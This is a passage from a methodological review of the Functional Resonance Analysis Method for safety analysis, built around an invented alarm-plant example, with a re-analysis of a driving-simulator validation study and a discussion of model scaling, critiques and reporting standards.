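- Dependability: the analyst documents each step, so that others can follow how the account came about.
- Confirmability: readers can trace each claim to evidence and see that it does not rest on the analyst's preferences.

Ana's account could meet most of these criteria. The night shift would recognise it, and she could describe the plant and her interviews in detail. It fails on confirmability because she based her rating of the alarm on a default assumption, without evidence. That rating is the entry that misled her, and a reviewer could find it by checking confirmability, without building a second model.

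A more practical standard is whether the recommended changes work. According to Sujan and colleagues' summary, three of their five studies have no data on actual improvements, and the fluoride study's researchers tested only whether dentists found the approach feasible and useful. They concede that, without a controlled trial, they cannot tell whether simply asking dentists about the obstacles would have led to similar advice. The neurosurgery team later evaluated its changes with a different method.

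Sujan and colleagues report that analysts usually leave implicit which kind of FRAM they are doing. Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues (2026), in *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare*, examined 33 studies by safety engineers, human factors researchers and health services researchers. They found that most were unclear about the kind of knowledge being claimed, which makes the studies hard to compare and their results hard to use. The two papers share several authors, and Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiences may be more alike than those of a broader group, so the distinction needs support from researchers who did not help develop it.

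McMillan's study mixes the reflexive and computational approaches. He describes FRAM as an interpretive method that involves subjectivity, like other qualitative methods, which fits the reflexive approach. He also warns that nobody has validated his model's accuracy, which is a concern of the computational approach. Sujan and colleagues see no hard division between the two, so mixing them is legitimate, but readers then need to know which parts of the model McMillan offers as fact and which as his reading of the survey.

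### Sources, reviewers and reports

Consulting several sources helps most with the differences that matter. If Ana and Ben had each interviewed both shifts and the engineer, both would have heard about the late alarm and the skipped test. One diagram would still have had five hexagons and the other six, but that difference would have been harmless.

Stopping when new interviews add no functions is poorly suited to this purpose. The researchers who studied blood-thinning drugs used that rule with 18 staff in two hospitals, and Ben would have met it easily. His model included the handwheel test from the start, so no later interview would have added it. He lacked an interviewee who sometimes skips the test. An analyst could instead continue until new interviews stop changing the variability ratings, though this would take longer.

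Asking workers to review a model tests whether it is credible more than whether analysts would agree on it. For *Using FRAM beyond safety*, researchers interviewed 22 human factors practitioners, built a model with 29 functions from the interviews, and then asked the practitioners to validate it. That can catch misunderstandings, but people tend to recognise a model made from their own interviews, so the night shift would approve Ana's version and the day shift would approve Ben's. The plant would learn more if each shift reviewed the other's model. In the fifth study that Sujan and colleagues discuss, on blood samples in Scottish hospitals, the researchers built the model with transfusion practitioners and then checked it with the staff responsible for governance and improvement. The second group was new to the model, although people in such posts may know the procedures better than they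 know how others do the work.

Standard reporting would address a different problem, that readers can't see how an analyst arrived at a model. Sujan and colleagues suggest a structured guideline, provided it leaves room for FRAM's flexibility. They want analysts to think through what data they used, how finely they divided the work and where they set the boundary. Lounsbury and colleagues also call for guidelines. In *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*, Slater proposes a reporting tool for practitioners, mainly because the method remains underused outside research. He thinks FRAM's use for both computation and interpretation makes it versatile but may also explain why people apply it so unevenly.

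For the alarm plant, the most valuable part of such a report would be the source of each variability rating. Ana would have to write "on time, by default" beside the alarm, and Ben would have to write "precise, according to the day shift" beside the inspection. A manager who has never seen a FRAM diagram could read those two lines and ask the engineer and the night technician about them. The report would also need to list which variations the analyst considered together, because Ana and Ben each examined only one at a time.

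Analysts may fill in a form as a routine after they have made up their minds, and a guideline strict enough to make studies comparable could leave no room for the open-ended accounts that reflexive users value. Lounsbury and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether stating one's assumptions improves a FRAM analysis. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same recorded interviews, ask only one group to complete the form, and compare how many of the known variations each group finds.

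## Do a FRAM model's predictions come true?

Ana and Ben could agree on every function and both be wrong about the plant, so somebody has to compare the model with events. Because the couplings in a FRAM model are only potential, a late alarm that makes no difference to the technician one afternoon does not contradict the model. Researchers can therefore test only an instantiation. It gives them no absolute figures, so they have to rely on the relative claim that if an Output changes, the functions that use it should change too.

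Grabbe and colleagues based a test on that claim. They distinguish verification, which checks that a model is built correctly, from validation, which checks that it is the right model for its purpose. Researchers can validate a model by comparing its results with the real system, or with theory and earlier studies. When they cannot observe the whole system, they can change something in the model and judge whether the reaction is plausible. Grabbe and colleagues combine these approaches: they alter the Output of one function, use the couplings to predict which other functions should react, and then observe what those functions do.

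At the alarm plant, an experimenter would delay the alarm and hold everything else steady. The inspection receives the alarm directly, so the model implies that it will change. The model implies no change in the alarm policy, because no coupling leads back to management. Each function the experimenter checks then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model implied a change and whether one occurred.

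| | The function changed | The function did not change |
|---|---|---|
| The model implies a change | Hit | False alarm |
| The model implies no change | Miss | Correct rejection |

The experimenter would leave out the closing of the valve, because the alarm affects it only through the inspection. Grabbe and colleagues test only direct couplings. They argue that these also account for indirect effects, because if one function affects a second and the second affects a third, the first affects the third. But the first does not always affect the third. A technician who walks faster to make up a three-minute delay has reacted to the late alarm, but the operator still receives her finding on time.

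### Forty drivers and an overtaking manoeuvre

The researchers applied the test to their own model of one car overtaking another on a country road. The model has 285 functions, of which 210 are foreground functions, and they judged it practically impossible to test them all. They chose two, the driving of the car in front and the driving of the oncoming cars, because both strongly affect the rest of the model.

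Forty German drivers used a simulator, a BMW body with the road projected in front and behind. Each came up behind a car doing 80 km/h on a 2,500-metre straight with a 100 km/h limit. Cars approached in the other lane at 100 km/h, with ten gaps between them. The first four gaps lasted 10 seconds and the other six lasted 12. Earlier studies had put the typical gap drivers accept at 9.9 to 11.5 seconds, so the early gaps were tight. The drivers had to overtake before the straight ended, obey the traffic rules and otherwise drive as they normally would.

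The researchers disturbed the lead car by making it brake and accelerate abruptly and weave. They disturbed the oncoming cars by speeding them up to 120 km/h, which cut the gaps to about 8.3 and 10 seconds. Each driver did three drives in each of three settings: one undisturbed, one with the lead car disturbed and one with the oncoming cars disturbed. The basic setting had sunshine and a car in front, the second replaced the car with a truck, and the third had fog and rain. Half the drivers also saw a countdown that ran out as the fourth gap passed, which was meant to push them into the tight gaps.

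The researchers checked only functions that the participants themselves performed. Of the 28 they checked for the disturbed lead car, the model coupled 23, such as judging the lead car's speed, directly to that car. It implied that the other 5, such as observing the road behind, would not react. Of the 15 they checked for the oncoming cars, the model predicted that 8 would react and 7 would not.

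They measured driving actions from simulator data such as speed and distance. For perceptions and judgements, they asked drivers after each drive to rate the timing and precision of each on seven-point scales, then multiplied the two ratings. Multiplying can hide a change. For example, a driver who goes from "too early" (1) with "acceptable" precision (4) to slightly late and precise scores 4 both times.

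### The scores

Accuracy is the share of checked functions for which the model correctly predicted a change or no change. Grabbe and colleagues set the threshold at 70 percent, the bottom of the range that earlier studies had treated as acceptable agreement. In the basic setting without the countdown, the model scored 79 percent for the lead car and 53 percent for the oncoming cars.

They also required the hit rate, the share of functions that changed for which the model had implied a change, to reach the bar. It was 81 percent for the lead car and 56 percent for the oncoming cars, so they accepted the model as predictively valid for the lead car in the basic setting and rejected it for the oncoming cars. In both cases, the model did poorly on functions that stayed the same. It got none of them right for the lead car, but only one function stayed the same there, so that figure means little.

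In the other five combinations of setting and countdown, accuracy ranged from 64 to 79 percent for the lead car and from 27 to 67 percent for the oncoming cars. Results for individual functions changed more between settings than these totals show. The model implies the same reactions in every setting, so a function's result can differ between two settings only if drivers reacted in one and not the other.

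| Comparison | Lead car: results that differ (of 28) | Oncoming cars: results that differ (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck against basic | 5 (18%) | 8 (53%) |
| Fog and rain against basic | 4 (14%) | 4 (27%) |
| Countdown against none, basic | 2 (7%) | 7 (47%) |
| Countdown against none, truck | 7 (25%) | 10 (67%) |
| Countdown against none, fog and rain | 9 (32%) | 8 (53%) |

Grabbe and colleagues give 33 percent for the oncoming cars in fog and rain, but their function-by-function results show 4 differences out of 15, which is 27 percent. Their other percentages match. Accuracy for the oncoming cars stayed at 53 percent in fog and rain only because two predictions that became correct offset two that became wrong, so a steady total can mislead.

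The countdown rows need caution. Although almost all the drivers with the countdown tried to overtake before it expired, they reported slightly less time pressure than drivers without it, perhaps because missing the deadline had no consequences. The rows also compare two different groups of 20 people, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the countdown.

Grabbe and colleagues conclude that the model's predictive validity is limited, and that analysts have to adapt a FRAM model whenever conditions change.

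### A rule that does better

The function-by-function results allow a stricter check that Grabbe and colleagues do not make. The figures below are new calculations from their published results for the basic setting without the countdown.

| | Lead car | Oncoming cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 22 | 5 |
| False alarms | 1 | 3 |
| Misses | 5 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy of the model | 79% | 53% |
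| Accuracy of "everything changes" | 96% | 60% |
| Matthews correlation | −0.09 | 0.05 |

Someone who had never heard of FRAM could have been more accurate than the model, for both the lead car and the oncoming cars, by predicting that every function would change. That prediction would have been right for 27 of the 28 functions checked for the lead car and 9 of the 15 checked for the oncoming cars.

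The Matthews correlation measures whether predictions carry any information about what happened. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means that they carry none. It uses all four counts, so nobody can raise it by always giving the same answer:

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

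For the lead car this is (22 × 0 − 1 × 5) ÷ √(23 × 27 × 1 × 5), or about −0.09. For the oncoming cars it is (5 × 3 − 3 × 4) ÷ √(8 × 9 × 6 × 7), or about 0.05. Both are close to zero. The lead-car figure is weak evidence, because with only one unchanged function, the data could barely test whether any model can separate changed functions from unchanged ones.

Grabbe and colleagues knew that other researchers recommend this measure for validating ergonomics methods, but they thought it too harsh for a model with such a wide scope. They could also test far more functions that should react than functions that should not. They wrote that accuracy seemed more appropriate "to obtain a high validity score". They added the hit rate and the matching rate for unchanged functions because accuracy alone can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other.

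The rule also does well in the other settings.

| Setting | Lead car: model | Lead car: "everything changes" | Oncoming cars: model | Oncoming cars: "everything changes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 79% | 96% | 53% | 60% |
| Truck | 75% | 79% | 27% | 47% |
| Fog and rain | 64% | 82% | 53% | 87% |
| Basic, countdown | 79% | 89% | 47% | 53% |
| Truck, countdown | 79% | 89% | 67% | 73% |
| Fog and rain, countdown | 68% | 71% | 53% | 33% |

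The model does better in only one of the twelve comparisons, for the oncoming cars in fog and rain with the countdown. Across all six settings, when the lead car was disturbed, 86 percent of the functions the model predicted would react did so, but so did 80 percent of those it predicted would not. For the oncoming cars, the figures were 58 and 60 percent. The comparisons are not independent, because they involve the same drivers and largely the same functions, but their results are similar.

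The choice of functions may have counted against the model. Nobody would expect all 285 functions to react to a weaving car, and if the test had included more of the remote ones, the model might have correctly predicted that many of them would not change. But the researchers could check only a few functions that should have stayed the same, and most of those changed, so the experiment gives no evidence that the remote ones would have stayed the same.

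### What counted as a change

Nearly every function changed, which may be because of how the researchers defined a change. For each function, they calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from the average and spread of the undisturbed drives, and treated the distance from the average to the edge of that interval as the largest ordinary fluctuation. They counted the function as changed if the average absolute difference between each driver's disturbed and undisturbed drives was significantly larger than that fluctuation.

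The researchers compare the interval to the normal ranges that doctors use for blood pressure, but a confidence interval for an average is much narrower. A normal range covers most individuals and extends about two standard deviations either side of the average. A confidence interval shows how precisely the average has been estimated, and with 20 drivers it extends less than half a standard deviation either side. If the researchers used the interval they name, their allowance for ordinary fluctuation was about a quarter as wide as a normal range.

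Suppose drivers' average speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h, which makes the allowance about 4.7 km/h. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from lasting differences between drivers and half from each driver's variation between drives. Two drives by the same person under identical conditions will then differ by about 8 km/h on average. Increases and decreases do not cancel out, because the researchers took absolute differences. In this example the test would show a change more often than not, even though nobody had disturbed anything.

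The researchers may have meant a true normal range, despite the name, in which case ordinary fluctuation would rarely count as a change. But drivers would then have had to shift by about two standard deviations on average on 27 of 28 functions, including how they observed the road behind them. That is hard to believe, and it seems likelier that some of the hits and misses are noise.

Noise does not explain every result. One function, merging back into the starting lane, counted as unchanged in all twelve comparisons. It records how often drivers pulled out to overtake and then gave up, and probably few did.

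So the experiment cannot show whether the model is good or bad. Even a perfect model would have had predictions marked wrong if the test had mistaken ordinary fluctuation for change. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that each driver should ideally have repeated the undisturbed drives, to show how much driving varies under the same conditions, but they decided against it because the sessions were already long. A test of a smaller model could include these repeats, and could check as many functions that should stay the same as functions that should react.

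### Calibration instead of validation

The researchers see difficulties in the approach itself that better statistics would not remove. There are many functions, and an experimenter cannot be sure that everything else stays constant, because a weaving car may affect functions that nobody is measuring. Some functions, especially thoughts, cannot be changed in isolation. Nobody knows in advance how strong a disturbance has to be before a coupled function reacts. And when the disturbed function feeds into two others that also affect each other, the experimenter cannot separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

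Another reason they give is that a function may react only when several things that feed it vary at once, an idea central to FRAM. At the alarm plant, the vent opens only when a late alarm and a hurried inspection coincide. An experimenter who varied one function at a time would find real couplings there but would never see the vent open. The driving experiment likewise tested whether couplings exist, but it did not test resonance.

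Grabbe and colleagues therefore propose using such experiments to calibrate a FRAM model rather than validate it. An analyst would pick a few interesting functions, see how drivers react, and correct the model's couplings. They consider the approach unsuitable for final design approval in safety-critical systems. They cannot tell whether the model's shortfall comes from FRAM or from how they applied it.

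The results for the basic setting would require corrections to 13 functions. The corrected model would fit the basic drives perfectly because the analyst had fitted it to them. In the truck setting, it would be right about 23 of 28 functions for the lead car and 7 of 15 for the oncoming cars, while the rule "everything changes" would be right about 22 and 7. In fog and rain, the corrected model would be right about 24 and 11, and the rule about 23 and 13. Calibrating the model on one setting therefore adds almost nothing to its accuracy in the next, at least with this measure of change. Analysts would have to test a calibrated model on new drivers before anyone relied on it.

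*Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* reports agreement among its contributors that reliability, validity and prediction are problems for this family of methods in general, not just FRAM.

### Expert review and model checking

Experts who review a FRAM model can recognise the functions and confirm that one depends on another. They are less able to judge what happens when two variations coincide, because they may never have seen this happen, or not noticed when it did. For example, the technician and the operator at the plant could approve every coupling in the alarm model and still be surprised by the vent.

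Some researchers also compare a model with past accidents. Bridges and colleagues studied hunters who failed to identify their targets. They drew small FRAM models of real accidents from the reports and checked the logic of their overall model against them. This adds evidence from outside the interviews, but only from cases that ended badly, so it does not show how often the same variations occur without an accident.

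Expert review is relevant to content validity. For construct validity, Grabbe and colleagues cite FRAM's basis in systems theory and the credibility it has gained among users over a decade. That credibility shows that users like FRAM, but they might like it because it helps them organise their interviews, so their approval is not evidence for the theory.

Formal model checking is a different test, in which a program explores every state that a formal description can reach and reports any that break a stated requirement. Yang and Tian combined it with FRAM and later, with a colleague, applied it to an air traffic management system. At the alarm plant, the requirement might be that the valve is shut within twenty minutes. The checker would go through every combination of a prompt or late alarm with a full or hurried inspection and report the one that breaks the requirement. Ana and Ben each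 missed that combination.

The checker can find it only if the description includes both variations. In Ana's model the alarm is always on time, so the checker would find no violation and the plant would appear safe. Model checking is therefore verification. It shows what follows from the description, but not whether the description is true of the plant.

### Can resonance explain anything that happens?

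Critics also suspect that functional resonance cannot be proved wrong. After any accident, an analyst can find variations that preceded it and say that they resonated. If the accident had not happened, she could say that the same variations had damped each other, so the idea does not explain either outcome.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer who advocates a rival approach, comes close to making this charge. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, criticises Safety-II, Hollnagel's name for managing safety by studying how things go right. She objects to his principle that successes and failures happen in much the same way, arguing that if the results differ, something in the explanations must differ too. She thinks he can at most mean that every outcome involves people making adjustments, which is a general assumption about causes and does not explain any particular loss. She found no formal definition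 of functional resonance in his two books on Safety-II, and no accident that he explained with it. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that "goes right" and "goes wrong" are too vague to be useful, since a chemical plant can meet its production quota while polluting more.

Her main complaint about resonance, however, is that it explains too little. She sees no approximate adjustments when a car's brakes leak fluid and fail, or when moisture corrodes a tank until it bursts. She thinks resonance might fit a few accidents, such as those in which a pilot's corrections make an aircraft swing more and more, but she does not accept it as a general theory.

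Parts of her critique are weaker than they look. She writes that she has no experience with FRAM and cannot evaluate it. She also says she could find no published example for a complex real system, but the review by Patriarca and colleagues from the same year includes many documents about aviation. She worked only from the two Safety-II books, which are about managing safety, not how to carry out a FRAM analysis. Her point about explanations stands, though. People adjust to conditions on both the usual night and the bad night at the plant. The three extra minutes before the alarm and the skipped test explain the scalding, and an analyst has to name them.

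The complaints that resonance explains too little and that it explains everything rest on different meanings of "variability". If variability means the adjustments that people make, a leaking brake is a clear counterexample, and resonance is not a general theory of accidents. If it means any difference in any function's Output, the leak is variability in the function "to hold brake pressure" and is no longer a counterexample. But the claim that variability causes accidents then has no content, because no accident could occur without it. FRAM uses the broad definition, so its users have to explain which variations caused an accident and how, rather than only that variability did.

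They can say this before or after the event, but only a claim made beforehand tests the model. Suppose that on another night the alarm is late and the technician skips the test, but the operator happens to be carrying the long key and shuts the valve in time. An analyst who hears about it the next morning can add the key to her model and report that the operator damped the variation. She may well be right, but she was never at risk of being wrong. If she had written beforehand that a late alarm and a skipped test together would take the valve past twenty minutes, that night would have contradicted her prediction, and she would have had to learn about the key.

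Even the driving experiment, which was designed to expose a model to failure, allows this freedom. Under their procedure, Grabbe and colleagues count a coupling as invalid if the predicted reaction does not appear. In discussing the procedure's limits, however, they say that the coupling may still be valid, because the reaction may need several variations at once. Both statements are reasonable, but together they mean that the absence of a predicted reaction cannot refute a coupling. A reaction that the model did not predict is only slightly stronger evidence against it, since the reaction may have come indirectly through functions that nobody measured.

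An analyst can reduce this freedom by stating in advance what would count against the model, especially if she uses numbers. The alarm model is easy to refute because, with its invented times, it predicts that the valve will close at minute 22 on a night with both variations and no key to hand. The usual ratings of timing and precision leave more room for reinterpretation. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* is an attempt to let analysts model such combined effects quantitatively. That would make models easier to refute, though somebody would still have to collect the measurements.

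### Which uses need predictions

Defenders of FRAM can answer that these criticisms hold it to the wrong standard, because a method for understanding work need not forecast anything. *Introduction to FRAM* presents the method as a way to describe outcomes. According to FRAM's page on its strengths, it helps a team ask questions before looking for answers, and it assumes nothing about specific causes and effects.

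The ergonomist John Annett's distinction between analytic and evaluative methods, which Grabbe and colleagues take up, offers a way to judge this reply. Analytic methods help people understand a system, while evaluative ones measure or predict something. Sound theory and credibility with experts may be enough for an analytic method, but an evaluative method also needs predictive validity. Grabbe and colleagues class FRAM as both, depending on how people use it. Annett's distinction doesn't match the one between computational and reflexive FRAM, because an analyst who offers only an interpretation may still recommend a change and expect it to work.

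*What is FRAM?*, on the method's website, lists four uses, and the reply covers them unequally.

| Use | What has to be true | Does the reply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring everyday work | Staff do the work, and vary it, as the model describes | Yes |
| Analysing a past event | The variations occurred, and the outcome would have been different without them | Partly |
| Analysing future risk | The combinations that the analyst singles out are the ones that can cause harm | No |
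| Designing a system | A change will have the effect that the analyst expects | No |

The reply is a good one when FRAM is used to explore everyday work. If the alarm model leads a manager to ask the technician what she does on busy nights, it has been useful even if it never forecasts anything. Its factual entries still have to be true, but the manager can check them by asking and looking. The example doesn't show that FRAM prompts better questions than an ordinary interview would. Grabbe and colleagues call FRAM's usefulness as an analytic method an open question that is difficult to settle objectively.

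An account of a past accident implies a prediction. If the late alarm contributed to the scalding, a prompt alarm would have prevented it or made it less likely. Nobody can rerun that night, but the plant could run drills with prompt and late alarms on an unpressurized vessel and see whether the technician hurries.

Risk assessment and design explicitly depend on predictions. An analyst who tells a plant that it doesn't need a second technician at night is predicting that one will be enough. If she is wrong, the richer understanding of the work that people gained from her model will not help the operator.

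A FRAM analysis ends in recommendations, and a recommendation implies a prediction, so even a study that begins as pure description rarely remains one. The plant can cheaply test the advice about the long key by timing drills with a stiff wheel before and after it moves the key. It would need to run enough drills under each arrangement to see how much the times vary when nothing has changed.

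## What happens when the model grows large?

The alarm model has eight couplings, so the plant could test every one with drills. Models of hospital pathways or road traffic have dozens or hundreds of functions, and critics complain that nobody can read such models or analyse them fully. How far they are right depends on the part of the work, because some parts grow in proportion to the number of functions and others grow much faster.

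### Counting couplings and states

If each of a model's n functions has one Output, the model has 5n(n − 1) possible couplings, because each Output could feed any of the five other aspects of the other n − 1 functions. The alarm model has five functions, which allow 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 couplings. The overtaking model that Grabbe's group built has 285 functions, which allow 5 × 285 × 284 = 404,700.

Nearly all of these couplings are absent. The alarm model has 8 of its possible 100, and the overtaking model has 799, or 0.2 percent of its possible couplings. An analyst asks what starts each foreground function, what it needs, what regulates it and so on, rather than going through the possible couplings one by one. Each question covers every possible source at once. That makes 20 questions for the alarm model and 1,050 for the 210 foreground functions of the overtaking model. The number of questions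 grows only in proportion to the number of foreground functions.

The shortcut is risky because a blank answer implies that the function needs nothing of that kind. The missing technician in the alarm model was one such blank. A reviewer can question 20 answers in an hour, but few reviewers will question all 1,050.

The number of possible combinations of variability grows much faster. Timing has four ratings and precision has three, but an Output that never arrives has no precision, which leaves ten possible states for each Output. The four foreground functions of the alarm model therefore have 10⁴ = 10,000 joint states, which a computer could go through in a moment. A model with 210 foreground functions has 10²¹⁰ joint states, far too many for any computer to go through.

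Analysts don't need to check every state, since in most of them nearly everything varies at once. The scalding at the plant required two variations, so pairs of functions are a reasonable place to start. The alarm model has 6 pairs of foreground functions and the overtaking model has 21,945. At five minutes a pair, checking the larger set would take about 1,830 hours, or a year of full-time work, and would not cover any combination of three.

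An analyst who checks only directly coupled pairs, of which the overtaking model has at most 799, would miss functions that affect a third function without affecting each other. At the plant, the number of technicians on duty has no link to the alarm device, but a late alarm on a thinly staffed night delays the valve more than a late alarm or thin staffing would alone. She therefore has to pick combinations by thinking through particular situations. With a small model, she can make up for a poor choice by also checking the remaining pairs.

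### How large published models are

*Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 health-care studies containing 113 FRAM diagrams. The reviewers could not analyse nine of the diagrams because the lines overlapped so much that they could not tell which functions the lines joined. The other 104 had 22.7 functions on average, of which 14.4 were foreground functions. Their sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.7 functions.

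The reviewers counted couplings by hand and warn that crossing lines may have caused errors. Their averages for the five receiving aspects add up to about 32 couplings per diagram. A model with 23 functions has 2,530 possible couplings, so a typical health-care diagram shows a little over 1 percent of them. The true average may be higher because the nine omitted diagrams were probably among the most crowded.

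An earlier proposal would limit health-care diagrams to 20 functions. Luijcks and colleagues found no evidence behind that number, but regard their own average of 22.7 as approximate support for it. That support is weak, because the average shows how many functions analysts tend to draw, not how many a reader can follow, and many of the diagrams were well over the limit.

Many studies also stop before the part of the analysis that grows fastest. All 68 studies described functions, but only 45 addressed how those functions vary, 30 addressed how variations combine, and 20 covered every step of the method. Luijcks and colleagues suggest that some researchers wanted only to understand a process, some may have run out of time, and some were probably clinicians who knew little about variability. Size may contribute too, since drawing 23 hexagons takes far less effort than working out how 14 of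 them can vary together.

### What a large model costs to build

Few researchers report how long a FRAM analysis took. The neurosurgery team spent 320 person-hours on 64 functions, or about five hours each. McMillan spent 40 hours on 43 functions, or just under one hour each, but he was working from answers he already had. At those rates, 285 functions would take between about 270 and 1,430 hours. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each extra function takes as long as the last, and the time spent on couplings may not grow in proportion to the number of functions.

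The most detailed account of a large model comes from Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, who wanted to compare a human driver with an automated one. They don't give their own working hours, but they describe the stages:

1. They translated an existing task analysis of driving into functions and couplings.
2. They watched and interviewed ten drivers in a simulator, for 30 minutes each, to correct the model.
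3. Two researchers each built an overall version, and then merged the two by discussion.
4. Seven human factors experts watched a 90-minute video about the model. The workshop planned for them proved inefficient, so the researchers held three meetings of two and a half hours, each for one group of experts, and a joint meeting of two hours.
5. To measure variability, they ran another simulator study with 30 drivers, interviewed 30 people for about an hour each, and questioned 12 specialists in automated driving.

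Up to 89 people took part. The simulator could measure only a few functions reliably, mainly actions such as keeping in lane, so most variability ratings for human drivers are people's estimates of their own driving. For the automated car, six specialists rated each function. Grabbe and colleagues call building the model and collecting the ratings "very time- and resource-consuming". Software made the later calculations fairly quick.

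Software has already made FRAM models easier to draw. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* reports that analysts once drew their models by hand, which discouraged people from using the method. Slater describes how to use a large language model, a program that generates text, to turn a written description of a process into a file that the FRAM Model Visualiser can open. His examples are making tea and preparing a ferry for departure.

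His instructions make each hand-off between activities an Output of one function and an Input of the next. A draft made this way is close to the flow chart that Hollnagel warns against, and the analyst still has to find the Preconditions, Resources, Controls and Times. She also has to find out what people really do, which took most of the effort in the overtaking study. Automatic drafting reduces the work of producing a large model but not the work of checking it.

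### Showing less at a time

Some remedies change how much of the model a reader sees without changing the model itself. Grabbe and colleagues sorted their functions into a grid of four road users (the overtaking car, the car in front, the car behind and the oncoming car) by five stages of overtaking, from following to getting back in lane. They adapted the layered framework of Patriarca and others, replacing its levels of abstraction with these stages.

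The grid's 20 cells average about 14 functions each, although the "following" stage holds far more than the others. A reader can take in one cell at a time, but its functions may connect to any other cell, so someone who studies only the overtaking driver's decisions will not see everything that affects them. The stages also reflect the overtaking car's point of view, and a model built around the oncoming driver might divide the same period differently.

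Slater's *Introducing Hierarchical Grouping in the FRAM Model Visualizer Sandbox* describes a feature in a test version of the Visualiser that groups several "child" functions under one "parent", which the reader can open to see the detail or leave closed. In his example, a Formula 1 pit crew's function of removing a tyre contains lifting the car, positioning the wrench, engaging the wheel nut and loosening it. Slater says users no longer have to choose between a tangled diagram and a shallow one.

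Grouping functions simplifies the display, but a closed group can also hide resonance. Suppose the plant's analyst puts the inspection and the closing of the valve into one parent, "to isolate the vessel". On a usual night the parent takes 13 minutes, and on the bad night it takes 17. A manager who sees only the parent learns that it is sometimes slow, but doesn't see the skipped handwheel test, the missing key or the coupling between them. The analyst also has to rate the parent's variability. She can guess it directly or work it out from the children, which requires the detail that grouping was meant to spare her.

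*FRAM for systemic accident analysis*, by Patriarca, Del Pinto and colleagues, replaces the lines with a matrix, devised for a study of the 1991 collision between two aircraft on a runway in Los Angeles. The matrix lists every coupling along both sides and marks a cell when one coupling leads to another through a function. The alarm model has 8 couplings, so its matrix has 64 cells, of which 8 are filled. Four columns are empty because nothing in the model leads to the alarm policy, and the table below omits them. Each entry names the aspect through which the coupling on the left enters the function.

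| Coupling | Leads to pressure reading | Leads to alarm | Leads to inspection finding | Leads to valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring order | Input | | | |
| Alarm criterion | | Control | | |
| Deadline for inspecting | | | Time | |
| Deadline for shutting | | | | Time |
| Pressure reading | | Input | | |
| Alarm | | | Input | |
| Inspection finding | | | | Input |
| Valve shut | Input | | | |

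The column for the inspection finding has two entries, the deadline and the alarm, which are the two influences that hurried the technician. A reader can find them without tracing a line. The matrix adds no scores or weights, so it requires no new judgement, but it still relies on the judgement used to work out how functions depend on each other. Patriarca and colleagues write that this work is "not an algorithmic process", and the matrix can only be as good as that work. The matrix also grows quickly. The overtaking model would need 799 rows and 799 columns, or 638,401 cells, so a reader would have to search it by computer.

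### Scoring and sampling

Other remedies direct the analyst to the parts of a model that seem to matter most. Grabbe and colleagues found that a purely qualitative analysis of their model was quickly becoming overwhelming, so they turned the ratings into numbers. An Output scores 1 if it is on time, 2 if too early, 4 if too late and 5 if it never comes. It also scores 1, 3 or 5 for precision, with 5 the least precise. They average each score, weighted by how often each state occurs, and multiply the two averages. They then multiply the result by factors for whether the receiving function amplifies the variation (2), leaves it unchanged (1) or damps it (0.5).

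To apply the method to the alarm plant, suppose the alarm is always precise, but too late on 20 percent of nights and otherwise on time. Suppose the inspection finding is always on time, but imprecise on 20 percent of nights and otherwise precise.

| Step | Alarm | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Timing score | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 | 1 |
| Precision score | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 |
| Timing factor | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.5 |
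| Precision factor | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 |
| Coupling score | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The inspection ranks first, so the plant would look at the technician before the instrument. If the researchers had scored "imprecise" as 3.5 instead of 5, the finding would have come out at 0.60 and the alarm would have ranked first, with no change at the plant. The ranking still depends on the analyst's judgement, but that judgement is now in a table of scores that few readers will question.

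The scores also don't reflect whether variations coincide, which matters because the vent opens only on nights with both the late alarm and the hurried inspection. If the two always fall on the same nights, the vent opens on 20 percent of nights. If they never do, it never opens. The coupling scores are 0.64 and 0.72 in both cases, because the method uses how often each function varies but not when.

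Grabbe and colleagues then weight each function by its place in the network. They combine eight measures, including how many links the function has, how many of those lead to other road users, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two other functions. Each measure gets a weight from 1 to 4. They call the choice of these weights subjective and say the combined measure is a theoretical concept that still needs empirical validation.

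The last choice is where to cut the ranking. The usual rule would have singled out five functions as risky for the human driver. The researchers wanted a larger set, so they chose a later cut-off in the same ranking, which gave 23.

The researchers do offer some outside evidence. On rural roads, overtaking despite oncoming traffic causes 42 percent of fatal overtaking accidents, and errors in returning to the lane cause 14 percent. The model identified the functions for judging whether it is safe to overtake and for merging back as critical. It did not identify the second most common cause, overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear, which accounts for 19 percent. The match is encouraging but loose, since the researchers decided which functions corresponded to which causes after they had the ranking.

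*FRAMalyse* (Grabbe and Du, 2025) presents a free program that runs these calculations on models imported from the Visualiser. An analyst can filter the network by road user, stage or type of function, or click on a function to highlight those directly upstream and downstream of it. For a model with 799 couplings, this is an improvement on a single drawing. The program also lists the highest-ranked functions and compares different instantiations. So far only colleagues have tried it, and it treats a model as a snapshot, so it does not show how variation builds up around a loop over time.

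Grabbe and Du complain that everyone now makes their own evaluations from FRAM's numbers, which makes results hard to compare. Their program gives analysts the same charts, but users can change every score, weight and threshold, so two hospitals that use different weights would get similar-looking charts that they could not compare. A report would need to print the settings, and preferably a second ranking with different ones, which the program can easily produce. Functions that rank near the top in both deserve attention first.

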